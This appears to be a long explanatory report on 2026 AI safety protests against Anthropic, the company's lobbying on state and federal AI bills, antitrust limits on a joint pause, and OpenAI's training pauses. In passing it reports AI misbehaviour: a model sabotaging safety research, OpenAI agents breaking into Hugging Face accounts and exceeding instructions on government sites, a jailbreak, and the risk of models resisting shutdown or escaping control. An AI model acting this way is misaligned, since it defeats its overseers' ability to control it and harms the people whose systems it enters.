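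Stop AI's demand also applies to every developer, and Reichstadter has blocked the doors of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The group is more hostile than PauseAI to people who try to make a company safer from within, and one member called the chair of Anthropic's Trust a murderer. In Stop AI's view, a trustee who helps Anthropic earn the public's confidence may be helping it do something nobody should do.

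The campaigners who singled out Anthropic came together later, around its stock market debut. They objected mainly to its use of AI to build better AI.

### The 2025 hunger strike and the march of March 2026

In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), he delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reports that Reichstadter ended the fast after 30 days. Anthropic continued to develop frontier models. Reichstadter had co-founded Stop AI, but both accounts describe the fast as his own protest.

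It inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to begin a shorter fast outside Google DeepMind in London. By March 2026 Trazzi was an organizer of Stop The AI Race, a separate campaign, which marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Reichstadter took part in the march, and its registration page lists 189 attendees. Futurism reports Trazzi's claim that the march was the biggest AI safety protest in American history.

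Stop The AI Race asked every chief executive to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other lab did the same. This was a much smaller request than Reichstadter's, because a company could accept it and keep training until all its rivals agreed. Amodei had already hinted at something similar. According to the page for the campaign's second march, which had the same demand, he said at Davos in January that he would "figure something out" if he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were the only ones in the race.

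### The rally on the day Anthropic went public

With only a couple of days' notice, another organizer, a campaign called Ban RSI, planned the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading. Ban RSI's page advertising the rally, *Their IPO. Our lives*, does not name any established group behind it.

RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, and the campaign wanted companies not to use any AI stronger than today's to develop its successor. Anthropic could still train and sell a more powerful Claude under this rule, but it could not use the new model for AI research. Ban RSI acknowledged that this would only keep progress from speeding up, not slow it down. It called the ban a bare minimum and said a full, coordinated pause would be better.

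The campaign chose Anthropic partly because of the date, since it wanted news coverage of the share sale to discuss danger as well as profit. It also argued that Anthropic had invested the most in self-improvement and had pushed other companies to do the same. It quoted Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company told investors that "each version of a Claude model assists in building the next". Davis reports that the company also said in the filing that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against self-improvement.

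Ban RSI responded to worries about China by saying that somebody had to go first. It added that China could easily steal American advances, so racing would not give companies time to secure their systems. This is a good argument against relying on a lead, but it does not show that Chinese developers would follow an American ban.

The LessWrong writer Raemon decided to attend the protest for similar reasons. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, Raemon (2026) argues that Anthropic's leaders are extremely overconfident about managing recursive self-improvement and that OpenAI would probably pursue it less eagerly without their example. Raemon also thinks the company steers politicians towards weak regulation.

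From talking to some Anthropic employees, Raemon understands the company's plan as racing to build the strongest AI it can still align, then using that AI to make the world safer. Raemon does not rule out that this could work and believes Amodei has real convictions. But Raemon argues that founders are often too optimistic about their plans, a mistake an ordinary startup can survive. Raemon concludes that Anthropic's employees would need a very strong reason to keep doing their normal jobs instead of arguing with their leaders or lobbying for laws that would restrain them.

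A reader replied that outsiders would find this hard to accept without evidence that Claude itself was misaligned. The model that had been caught sabotaging safety research was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The reply is a fair challenge to anyone who treats Anthropic as the most dangerous company, but it matters less to Raemon's argument, which is about what Anthropic might build next and how much it encourages others.

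More than 100 people came, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), while AFP's *We don't want to die* (2026) puts the number at around a hundred. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, gave a speech. The year before, he had founded Evitable, a group that organizes the public against large-scale AI risks. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, also attended. KQED found that the protesters' worries ranged from an AI bubble to companies doing research with models they could not control.

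The rally was scheduled for 11 a.m. to noon. By 2:30 p.m., most of the crowd had left and police had handcuffed at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). A police lieutenant told Pho that all four would get a ticket and a court date before being released. Stop AI demonstrators stayed outside the building afterwards. Ban RSI had invited people to a rally with signs, and its page didn't mention blocking doors, so the obstruction seems closer to Stop AI's usual approach than to the organizers' plan.

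A different coalition demonstrated the same day outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York, where Amodei and his colleagues rang the opening bell. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Climate Defiance, Stop Funding Billionaires, the city's Democratic Socialists and several other climate and left-wing groups. Some of their signs read "Freeze AI", which would also have suited the San Francisco rally, but others attacked "tech oligarchs". People can oppose billionaires or a public bailout without holding any view about extinction, so these groups' anger at Anthropic is little evidence of what AI safety campaigners think of it.

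### A protest that may have been too friendly

Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, praised the rally's energy but thought it was far too gentle, and worried that a reporter would take it for a family quarrel. One sign read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier", which addressed Anthropic as a friend who had broken a promise. Another read "What did METR see?", a reference to evidence that few passers-by would know about. A speaker who drew cheers by calling out "shut it down!" quickly returned to the microphone to explain that this meant only self-improvement.

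The protesters were friendly because they liked the people they were protesting against. Tadepalli quotes Hu, whom the journalist Michel Justen had interviewed for an article about the protest, as saying, "It's conflicting because we actually like these people." But Hu thought that well-meaning people often do great harm because of their position or biased reasoning.

Tadepalli helped organize a graduate student strike at the University of California in 2022. Most of the students liked their academic advisers, but the organizers did not soften their message, and the professors understood that it was not personal. By the same reasoning, Anthropic employees who fear AI self-improvement would not abandon the cause because a protest was too loud. The comparison is imperfect, since the strikers were not asking professors to give up part of their research. But employees who already agree with Hubinger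 that AI could kill everyone have probably heard harsher things than protest slogans.

Anthropic's leaders were less receptive to outside campaigners than these protesters hoped. Tadepalli cites a New York Times article by Jasmine Sun, published the day before the rally. Sun reported that some employees had asked whether Anthropic should stop training better models even if OpenAI did not. According to Sun, Amodei rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists. He said the company could pace itself without damaging its position.

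### Elliot Callender's hunger strike

Four days after the rally, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same building. He had protested against Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in the year. Neither Davis nor TechSpot describes him as acting for Stop AI or PauseAI. Sky Parker joined him for a planned four-day fast, and several others sat with him around a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving.

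Callender published eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them came true. Two were within Anthropic's power:

- It could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. The warning would have to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all try to gain resources or avoid being shut down. It would also have to mention how long researchers have discussed extinction, and an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into accounts on Hugging Face and three other services.
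- It could halt all AI research, development and training, and put at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty.

Callender would also stop if governments ratified a treaty halting AI development, or if the US government used executive powers to halt AI self-improvement in the United States. He would do the same if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, if his health declined past limits he had set, if somebody produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, or if he found a better use for his time.

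The two demands on Anthropic differ greatly. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the prospectus figures that Ban RSI published, so 80 percent of its revenue for that period would be about $26.6 billion. A warning would cost far less and would not slow training. It would also say plainly what Anthropic had told investors at greater length, which makes it a good test of Rob Bensinger's complaint that the company does not sound as worried as it should.

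Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, quotes Callender as saying "it would be bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for 40 days or more. Callender planned to take the demand for a warning to OpenAI next. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked about the protest.

When Callender was on his tenth day, Pho (2026) wrote in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* about a gap between the movement's urgency and its openness to drastic measures. The gap is real, but it isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because someone can expect AI to kill everyone and still think that blocking an entrance or going on hunger strike would make politicians less likely to listen.

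### Why many people who want a slowdown do not support PauseAI

Many more people in AI safety favour slowing AI down than support PauseAI. In a 2025 online discussion, a computer science student argued that this made no sense. The student said that either these people should back the organization publicly, or someone should find out why the idea was so much more popular than the group.

Some replies questioned PauseAI's accuracy. Its website proposed requiring government approval for training runs above a certain size, and gave a billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) as an example. One critic said he could train a model that size himself. The website also proposed banning models likely to score above 86 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, unless their safety could be guaranteed. Many models already scored higher and had done no obvious harm. The critic also thought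 the site's list of AI's dangers read as if the group had collected every bad thing it could find.

PauseAI's defenders replied that the proposals were probably out of date and that it was better to pause too early than too late. They saw the long list as a way to lead the public from familiar harms to the stranger idea of extinction. One said that PauseAI US did not make the same mistakes. These replies are partly reasonable, but an organization that asks governments to write strict rules should be able to keep its own proposals up to date.

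Others disliked protests. A supporter of PauseAI US answered that many observational studies and about four natural experiments linked nonviolent protests to the policies or votes that protesters wanted. He thought a few doubtful claims on a website were unlikely to reverse that effect. The critic replied that people could distrust this research, object to exaggeration on principle, or not want to be associated with it. The supporter admitted that backing PauseAI made him feel silly, because marching seemed less prestigious than research or writing policy reports. That feeling probably keeps some people away, but it isn't evidence against the group's strategy.

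The most common doubt was whether a pause could happen, since it would need the American government to lead a treaty against a technology that gives the United States an economic advantage. One participant feared that a pause on private companies would leave secret military projects as the most advanced in the world, and that no later treaty could control them. Another replied that secrecy would slow research considerably because scientists could no longer build on each other's discoveries, though he thought it very unlikely that governments would push the work into secrecy.

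Some people preferred to ask for modest transparency laws, which would be harder to attack. They feared that calling for a pause would get them excluded from policy discussions, especially since earlier warnings had come to look like false alarms. This objection has weakened since 2025 because Amodei has asked governments to help slow AI down and heads of state have called for pacing, which makes campaigners for slower progress sound less eccentric. A full pause still has far less official support.

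Ties to the companies also discourage support. People find it hard to campaign against an organization that employs their friends, as Hu's remark shows, and a researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic has another reason to stay quiet. These ties can also give people better information about the company, so reluctance to protest is not always a sign of bias. One participant in the 2025 discussion offered a different explanation: many people believed PauseAI wanted relatively responsible companies to stop alone, and they opposed that. PauseAI now says explicitly that it asks for a binding treaty and never for a unilateral pause.

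### PauseAI's case for more money

In June 2026 PauseAI asked the safety movement for money and answered several of these objections. It argued that policy experts often convince politicians who then do nothing, because no voters are pressing them to act. At a conference it held in the European Parliament that February, the Belgian MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group but asked for more public support. PauseAI wants to supply that support by training volunteers who can train others. It says letters from its members need not be eloquent, because politicians mostly pay attention to how many people write and how much they seem to care.

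PauseAI replied to critics who called a pause impossible that nobody stops the race partly because people believe it is unstoppable. It added that an organized public would help any serious safety policy, even if a pause never came. The second point is more useful for sceptics because they can accept it without expecting a treaty. But it depends on the public staying focused on catastrophic risk, and PauseAI itself worries that a large movement could drift into general hostility to technology.

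PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and said its remaining money would last until October 2026. It said it would need $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, and $3.5 million to expand in every area. Fournes was more than 80 percent confident that ten times the resources would let it build a large and effective movement within two years. Fournes was also asking for the money, so the forecast deserves some caution, though the group had achieved a fair amount with very little. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, and a march it co-organized in London in February drew around 300 people, which PauseAI said made it the largest AI safety protest up to then.

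Some readers wanted more information before donating. One argued that nobody could judge PauseAI without a fuller account of its history with PauseAI US, and found the first reply evasive. A staff member promised to say more later and explained that the group did not want to blur the distinction between the two organizations. Another reader asked whether volunteers knew how soon the money might run out.

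### What the protests changed

The protests have produced more protests. Reichstadter's fast led to Trazzi's, and six months later Trazzi helped bring a much larger crowd to Anthropic's offices. Ban RSI drew more than 100 people at very short notice, which suggests that by November 2026 the Bay Area had a pool of people ready to protest.

Any effect on Anthropic is harder to find. The best candidate is the company's conditional offer of June 2026, which was nearly what the marchers had asked for in March. But Amodei had hinted at something similar in January, and Anthropic justified the offer with evidence that Claude was speeding up the company's research. The march may have made the idea easier to raise publicly, but there is no sign that it caused the offer.

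Eleven days after the rally, Anthropic committed to its 14-day wait before using new models for AI research. The wait briefly restricts the practice that Ban RSI wanted to end. Amodei had already called for limits on self-improvement in September, before the rally and Callender's fast, so the timing is weak evidence that the protests influenced the commitment. Callender was not satisfied and was still refusing food outside the building two days later.

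## Allies and opponents on legislation and in the Pentagon dispute

Groups that want Anthropic to stop training models sometimes agree with it about legislation, and people who think well of the company sometimes disagree with it. Anthropic and many of its critics support laws on catastrophic risk, and both have objected when politicians tried to override state AI laws without a strong replacement. They disagree about how strict a law should be and how much to concede to get it passed.

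In a post on X on 7 December 2026, Dario Amodei argued that Anthropic has consistently sought the strongest rules that could realistically become law, and that safety advocates often misread the politics. A Chinese translation of the post is available in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Mikhail Samin argues that Anthropic weakened bills it claimed to welcome.

### California's SB 1047

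SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the largest AI models write and follow safety plans that included enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. The state could have sought large penalties from a company with an inadequate plan even if its model had done no harm.

Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. It mainly asked that the state hold companies liable for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing safety standards in advance. The attorney general could then have sued only once serious harm had happened or was imminent. Anthropic also opposed a new state agency that would define and audit safety requirements. Samin adds that it lobbied against whistleblower protections and against mandatory checks on customers' identities, which mattered much more to Amazon, one of its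 main investors, than to Anthropic.

Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. Its leaders had spent months on the first Responsible Scaling Policy, and applying it to a single product launch had exposed many ambiguities. That is a good reason not to write detailed safety methods into law, but it does little to justify opposing audits of whether a company follows its own plan, which Samin says Anthropic also resisted.

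Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, called Anthropic's amendments "a cynical procedural move" because they touched on the work of every committee in the legislature, which would have given each one another chance to stop the bill. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the bill could make America less competitive and that the company wanted to refocus it on frontier safety.

By Samin's count, legislators fully met five of Anthropic's nine requests and partly met three. Anthropic then sent Governor Gavin Newsom a mildly favourable letter. Samin complains that its subject line lacked the word "support", which letters backing a bill in Sacramento normally include, so the governor's staff would not have counted it. Amodei calls it a letter of cautious support and says he also phoned the governor. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

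Amodei had concluded early that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and Anthropic was not yet large. He says he spent many hours a day for several weeks reading the bill, asking other companies about their objections and drafting alternatives. He thinks those companies nearly softened their opposition, but they found even the amended version too strict. In his view, advocates helped create a lasting coalition against AI regulation by backing a bill that was too strong and turning it into a fight between camps on social media.

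The veto fits his reading of the politics, but it also means weakening the bill did not save it. Samin goes further and accuses Anthropic of trying to kill SB 1047. Some of his evidence comes from unnamed sources, and a company trying to kill the bill would have had little reason to call the governor to support it. His milder charge, that Anthropic asked for too little, is better supported. The company had promised to assume that alignment might be very hard, yet it wanted the state to wait until a catastrophe was imminent. Samin also says other AI companies behaved much worse, and that Anthropic's tolerance of the final bill made opponents' predictions of disaster less convincing.

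### Transparency laws in California and New York

Wiener returned in 2025 with a more modest bill, SB 53. In July he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that it would become a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies, based on recommendations from experts Newsom had convened. Anthropic supported the bill, and it became law that September. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law and that legislators gave up provisions on safety and liability.

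Amodei denies that Anthropic was content with a weak law. He says Wiener drew on a stronger draft that the company had written earlier, then compromised so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. According to Amodei, passing SB 53 made it possible to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also credits Anthropic with a key role in an Illinois law that he considers the strongest in the country.

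Samin complains that Anthropic's public position itself weakened. In July 2023 Amodei told the US Senate that the law should require tests and audits at regular points during training. Two years later, in a newspaper article opposing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, he wrote that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency". That would rule out audits and, as Samin points out, even a requirement that companies follow their own safety policies.

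The article shows how Anthropic can be both an ally and an obstacle. A ten-year ban would have blocked every strong state law, including any that PauseAI or ControlAI might want, so groups that reject the company's whole strategy had reason to welcome its opposition to the ban. But a legislator who followed the rest of Amodei's advice would have passed much less than those groups were asking for.

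New York's RAISE Act caused a sharper quarrel. Jack Clark, who speaks for Anthropic on policy, wrote that the bill could impose multi-million-dollar fines for "minor, technical violations", which he called a real risk to smaller companies. Samin calls this a lie, because the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing to train a frontier model. A defender of the bill told Clark publicly that courts usually reserve the largest fines for severe violations, and that the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents matched an existing rule for cyberattacks on financial firms.

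Clark's remark was misleading, intentionally or not. The most charitable reading is that a company that spends $100 million on one model may still be small beside Google. But most readers would have pictured a startup, and opponents of RAISE were already telling legislators that the bill would burden startups. New York enacted it despite this opposition.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on keeping limits on Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March, the technology blog Techdirt described the designation as Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's attempt to destroy a company for asking that AI not make its own decisions to kill. It contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, where Sam Altman had just told employees that they did not get to weigh in on whether particular military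 operations were good or bad.

Someone's view on halting AI development does not determine which side they should take in this dispute. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a contract limiting its military use would protect no one. But MIRI also worries about AI putting power in very few hands, which is a reason to want companies to refuse unlimited military use of their current systems. A PauseAI supporter could likewise approve of Anthropic's refusal and still protest outside its offices, because the refusal doesn't slow the training of the next Claude.

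Supporters of a halt have a harder time defending the principle that companies should be free to refuse a government, because their own proposals depend on states overruling AI developers. They can't object to state power over Anthropic as such, but they can object to what the Pentagon wanted to use that power for and to the lack of a fair procedure.

How the government restricts models became the main issue in June, when the Trump administration placed export controls on two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to them. Techdirt reports that the reason was a jailbreak that Amazon had alerted the government to. Some venture capitalists who had warned that the Biden administration would shut down powerful models approved of the controls. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants governments to be able to block dangerous models quickly, thought the administration's improvised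 approach had damaged relations with allies and confidence in American technology.

Anthropic's relations with parts of the government were still poor at the end of the year. In the December post that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei wrote that some agencies had treated the company with considerable hostility, partly because of its campaign for regulation.

### The draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. Safety advocates compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk. Both would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and RAISE, while leaving states free to protect children.

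Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The threat would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

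Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out the main objections:

- **Evaluators could certify themselves.** Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- **The court would have a lopsided task.** It would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not ask the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
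- **States would lose a way to intervene.** The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it already was.
- **The rules could not keep up.** The Commerce Department would have no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Only Congress could strengthen the law, although Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive the following year.

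Hashim also found that the draft handled company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic who also praises its models and some of its costly decisions, reached a similar verdict in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He judged the draft stronger than FRONTIER in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would remove so much state law.

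Anthropic ran into trouble partly because it offered a compromise when advocates thought they could get more. When Obernolte and Trahan released the first version of their AI bill in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By October, advocates were treating the resulting bill as a standard that Anthropic had failed to meet. In between, AI agents had caused several serious incidents, and employees of AI companies had warned of disaster. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would create a legal duty of care.

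Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft bill put the company's published policy framework into legal language at the request of congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to narrow the language overriding state law and was open to reconsidering the thresholds for danger, which came from California law. He defended the role of the courts by comparing the process to emergency orders over workplace hazards.

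Mowshowitz thought this comparison missed the point, since a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, while losing control of an AI system might be permanent. He wanted the government to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. His proposal addresses much of Anthropic's stated concern about abuse, because the company would still get a quick hearing before a judge. However, the company would lose sales during that hearing, which the draft's procedure largely avoids.

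Amodei later took responsibility, saying that Anthropic should not have made the text look like a complete bill and that the language on state law was too broad. He said he had not read it himself because it was a quick exercise, not a serious attempt to pass a law. The explanation is plausible, but it weakens his claim in the same post that Anthropic asks for exactly the same things in private as in public. The text that congressional offices received went further on state law than the company's public position.

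Amodei promised that Anthropic would support five measures in future bills: internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement, and limits on pace that could block unsafe models. Federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. These promises bring Anthropic much closer to its critics but may not win over Congress, since *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside the company.

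### Antitrust law and an agreed slowdown

Anthropic's June offer to pause if its rivals did the same faces a legal problem even if every company is sincere. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal regardless of the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

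The risk depends on how companies design the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger, and work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

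If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign a contract to stop, a court could find it automatically illegal. In a middle version, each company makes a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output.

Companies need firm commitments, inspections and penalties before they can trust one another to pause, but the same measures would help a plaintiff prove that they had made an illegal agreement. The companies could not count on a safety defence. An engineering association once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about a catastrophic risk to the public, but a company's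 lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from individual states.

The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Felstead also favors a narrow solution over a general exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion. He suggests that federal regulators explain when they would weigh the benefits of a safety agreement. A law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds would remove most of the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

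MIRI and PauseAI want a halt and ask governments for binding rules, which do not depend on a deal between competitors. This gives them an advantage over people who hope the companies will arrange a slowdown among themselves. Anthropic can also delay its own models without legal risk, though it expects a unilateral pause to achieve little.

### Whether a company has to lobby for its own interest

Some people in the safety movement think it hardly matters whether Anthropic's leaders are sincere. They argue that a frontier developer needs enormous computing power, which it can get only with backing from investors and technology companies that expect a return. They think those backers would take their money elsewhere if the developer kept giving up profit for safety, so any company that stays at the frontier has to behave like an ordinary business.

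Outside rules cost money and limit what a company can sell. On this argument, its policy staff will oppose such rules or shape them to suit their employer, and may do so without being told, to protect their shares and influence. On this view, legislators should treat Anthropic's proposals as corporate lobbying. The argument applies much less to technical safety research, since companies want their products to behave reliably.

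The October draft fits this well. It would have required audits that Anthropic could easily accept, while making it hard for any government to take its products off the market. Hashim saw the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious administration. That motive is understandable after the events of the spring and summer, but a law proposed for that reason can still protect the public poorly.

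Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits too, because the law mostly required disclosures that Anthropic was already making and that could burden a less careful rival. That support is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a law requiring it to change, though this does not make SB 53 a bad law.

Anthropic's opposition to SB 1047's rule on customer checks seems to have helped Amazon more than Anthropic, much as the argument predicts. But Amodei says an investor made extreme threats to get the company to oppose the bill completely, and the company still sent its cautious letter. Samin attributes Anthropic's better conduct to pressure from its staff and the need to keep up its image with them. If he is right, employees who care about safety also constrain the company commercially, and they can sometimes push against the investors.

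The Pentagon dispute is the strongest evidence against the claim that a frontier company has no choice. Anthropic kept its limits when the government was threatening a large part of its business, while OpenAI was more accommodating. Explaining the refusal as a way to recruit staff and impress other customers doesn't rescue the claim, because if giving way to the government and defying it both count as profit-seeking, the argument no longer predicts anything. However, the dispute was about what Anthropic would sell, and a company may be more willing to refuse a customer than to invite regulators to restrict it.

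Amodei accepts that Anthropic has some bias, but he asks critics not to dismiss its views for that reason. He argues that experience training and releasing models helps the company foresee how a law would work in practice. As an example, he compares letting officials block models at their own discretion with requiring them to justify each decision, for instance in court. He thinks having to give reasons makes officials more rigorous, whereas unlimited discretion, though it sounds stricter, often makes them careless and leads them to approve too much.

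He may be right about officials, and his argument is a reasonable defence of court review of their decisions. But it doesn't explain why the draft told judges to weigh the harm of blocking a model and not the harm of allowing it, or why it let evaluators certify themselves. Both provisions made the process easier for developers without making it more careful.

The waiting periods Amodei now wants in law would be a harder test for Anthropic than SB 53 was. If a legislator proposes the 60 to 90 days he has recommended, Anthropic will have to decide whether to support a required wait much longer than its own 14 days.

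## How the same groups treated OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

Most objections to Anthropic would apply to any developer that claims to be careful, and safety advocates raised several of them about OpenAI before Anthropic existed. Donors worried about AI once backed OpenAI because they trusted its leaders more than those of an established lab.

### Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

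When OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, its most prominent rival was DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought the year before. Rob Bensinger says MIRI privately expressed doubts about OpenAI early on. By his account, others replied that it was crucial to support Sam Altman and Elon Musk's project because Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, was untrustworthy. OpenAI's leaders also spoke openly about the risk of extinction, and they needed money, so a donor had a chance at board seats. This is one critic's recollection of private conversations, but the reasoning closely resembles the later case for Anthropic, in which Altman was the leader considered untrustworthy.

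In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership, not the money. Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work with one other director, and visit about once a week. He planned to encourage alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems.

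Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to organizations that were trying to build transformative AI, employed top researchers and were advancing the state of the art. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the best fits. Such organizations could make safety research more respectable, give people somewhere to do it, and help shape policy once powerful AI seemed near. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to spend a lot on a relatively small chance of a very large benefit.

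Open Philanthropy disclosed on the grant page that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave Open Philanthropy good insight into OpenAI but made its judgment of the lab less independent.

Critics objected to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting public validation as a safety project instead. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. That October, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, an eighth as much (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017). Jaan Tallinn had a similar worry about signalling when he invested in Anthropic in 2021.

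### Whether the grant did harm

Bensinger has called the grant a disaster. Karnofsky acknowledged in an interview that some people think OpenAI has done more harm than good by speeding up AI and adding to the hype. He agreed that, all else being equal, faster progress leaves less time to prepare.

In a later Effective Altruism Forum discussion, someone who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky defended the grant. This person thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without it, but would probably have either run short of money sooner and set up its for-profit company before 2019, or received more from its other donors.

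Another participant replied that frontier research is a gamble, so more money can still matter. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract investors. A lab with $30 million can run 30 experiments and has about a 26 percent chance of at least one success. A lab that can already afford 300 experiments has about a 95 percent chance, and another 30 add only about one percentage point. OpenAI's original backers had pledged up to $1 billion, so OpenAI looks like the second lab. But Bensinger remembers it struggling for cash despite Musk's promises, and if he is right, the grant may have mattered more than its defenders think.

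If the money changed little, the case for the grant depends on what Karnofsky achieved as a director. His defender said that he had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them, though legal limits might prevent a fuller account. That claim is modest compared with the test Open Philanthropy had set itself, which was whether the partnership concretely changed what OpenAI did.

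### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

In late September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its latest models, its second halt in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, agents found public information at the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

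OpenAI had paused without waiting for its rivals, which Anthropic had not promised to do in its June offer. But the pause was far from the binding international halt that PauseAI and MIRI want, and OpenAI would decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough. FLI's Mark Brakel made no exception for OpenAI when he called on 28 September for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI's earlier pause drew a mixed response from safety writers. In August the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening its safeguards after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critically dangerous hacking abilities. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's decision to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training as "a very good admission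 and change". Readers on LessWrong were more doubtful. One pointed out that OpenAI had paused only some of its reinforcement learning, for two weeks, although its largest planned run remained on hold.

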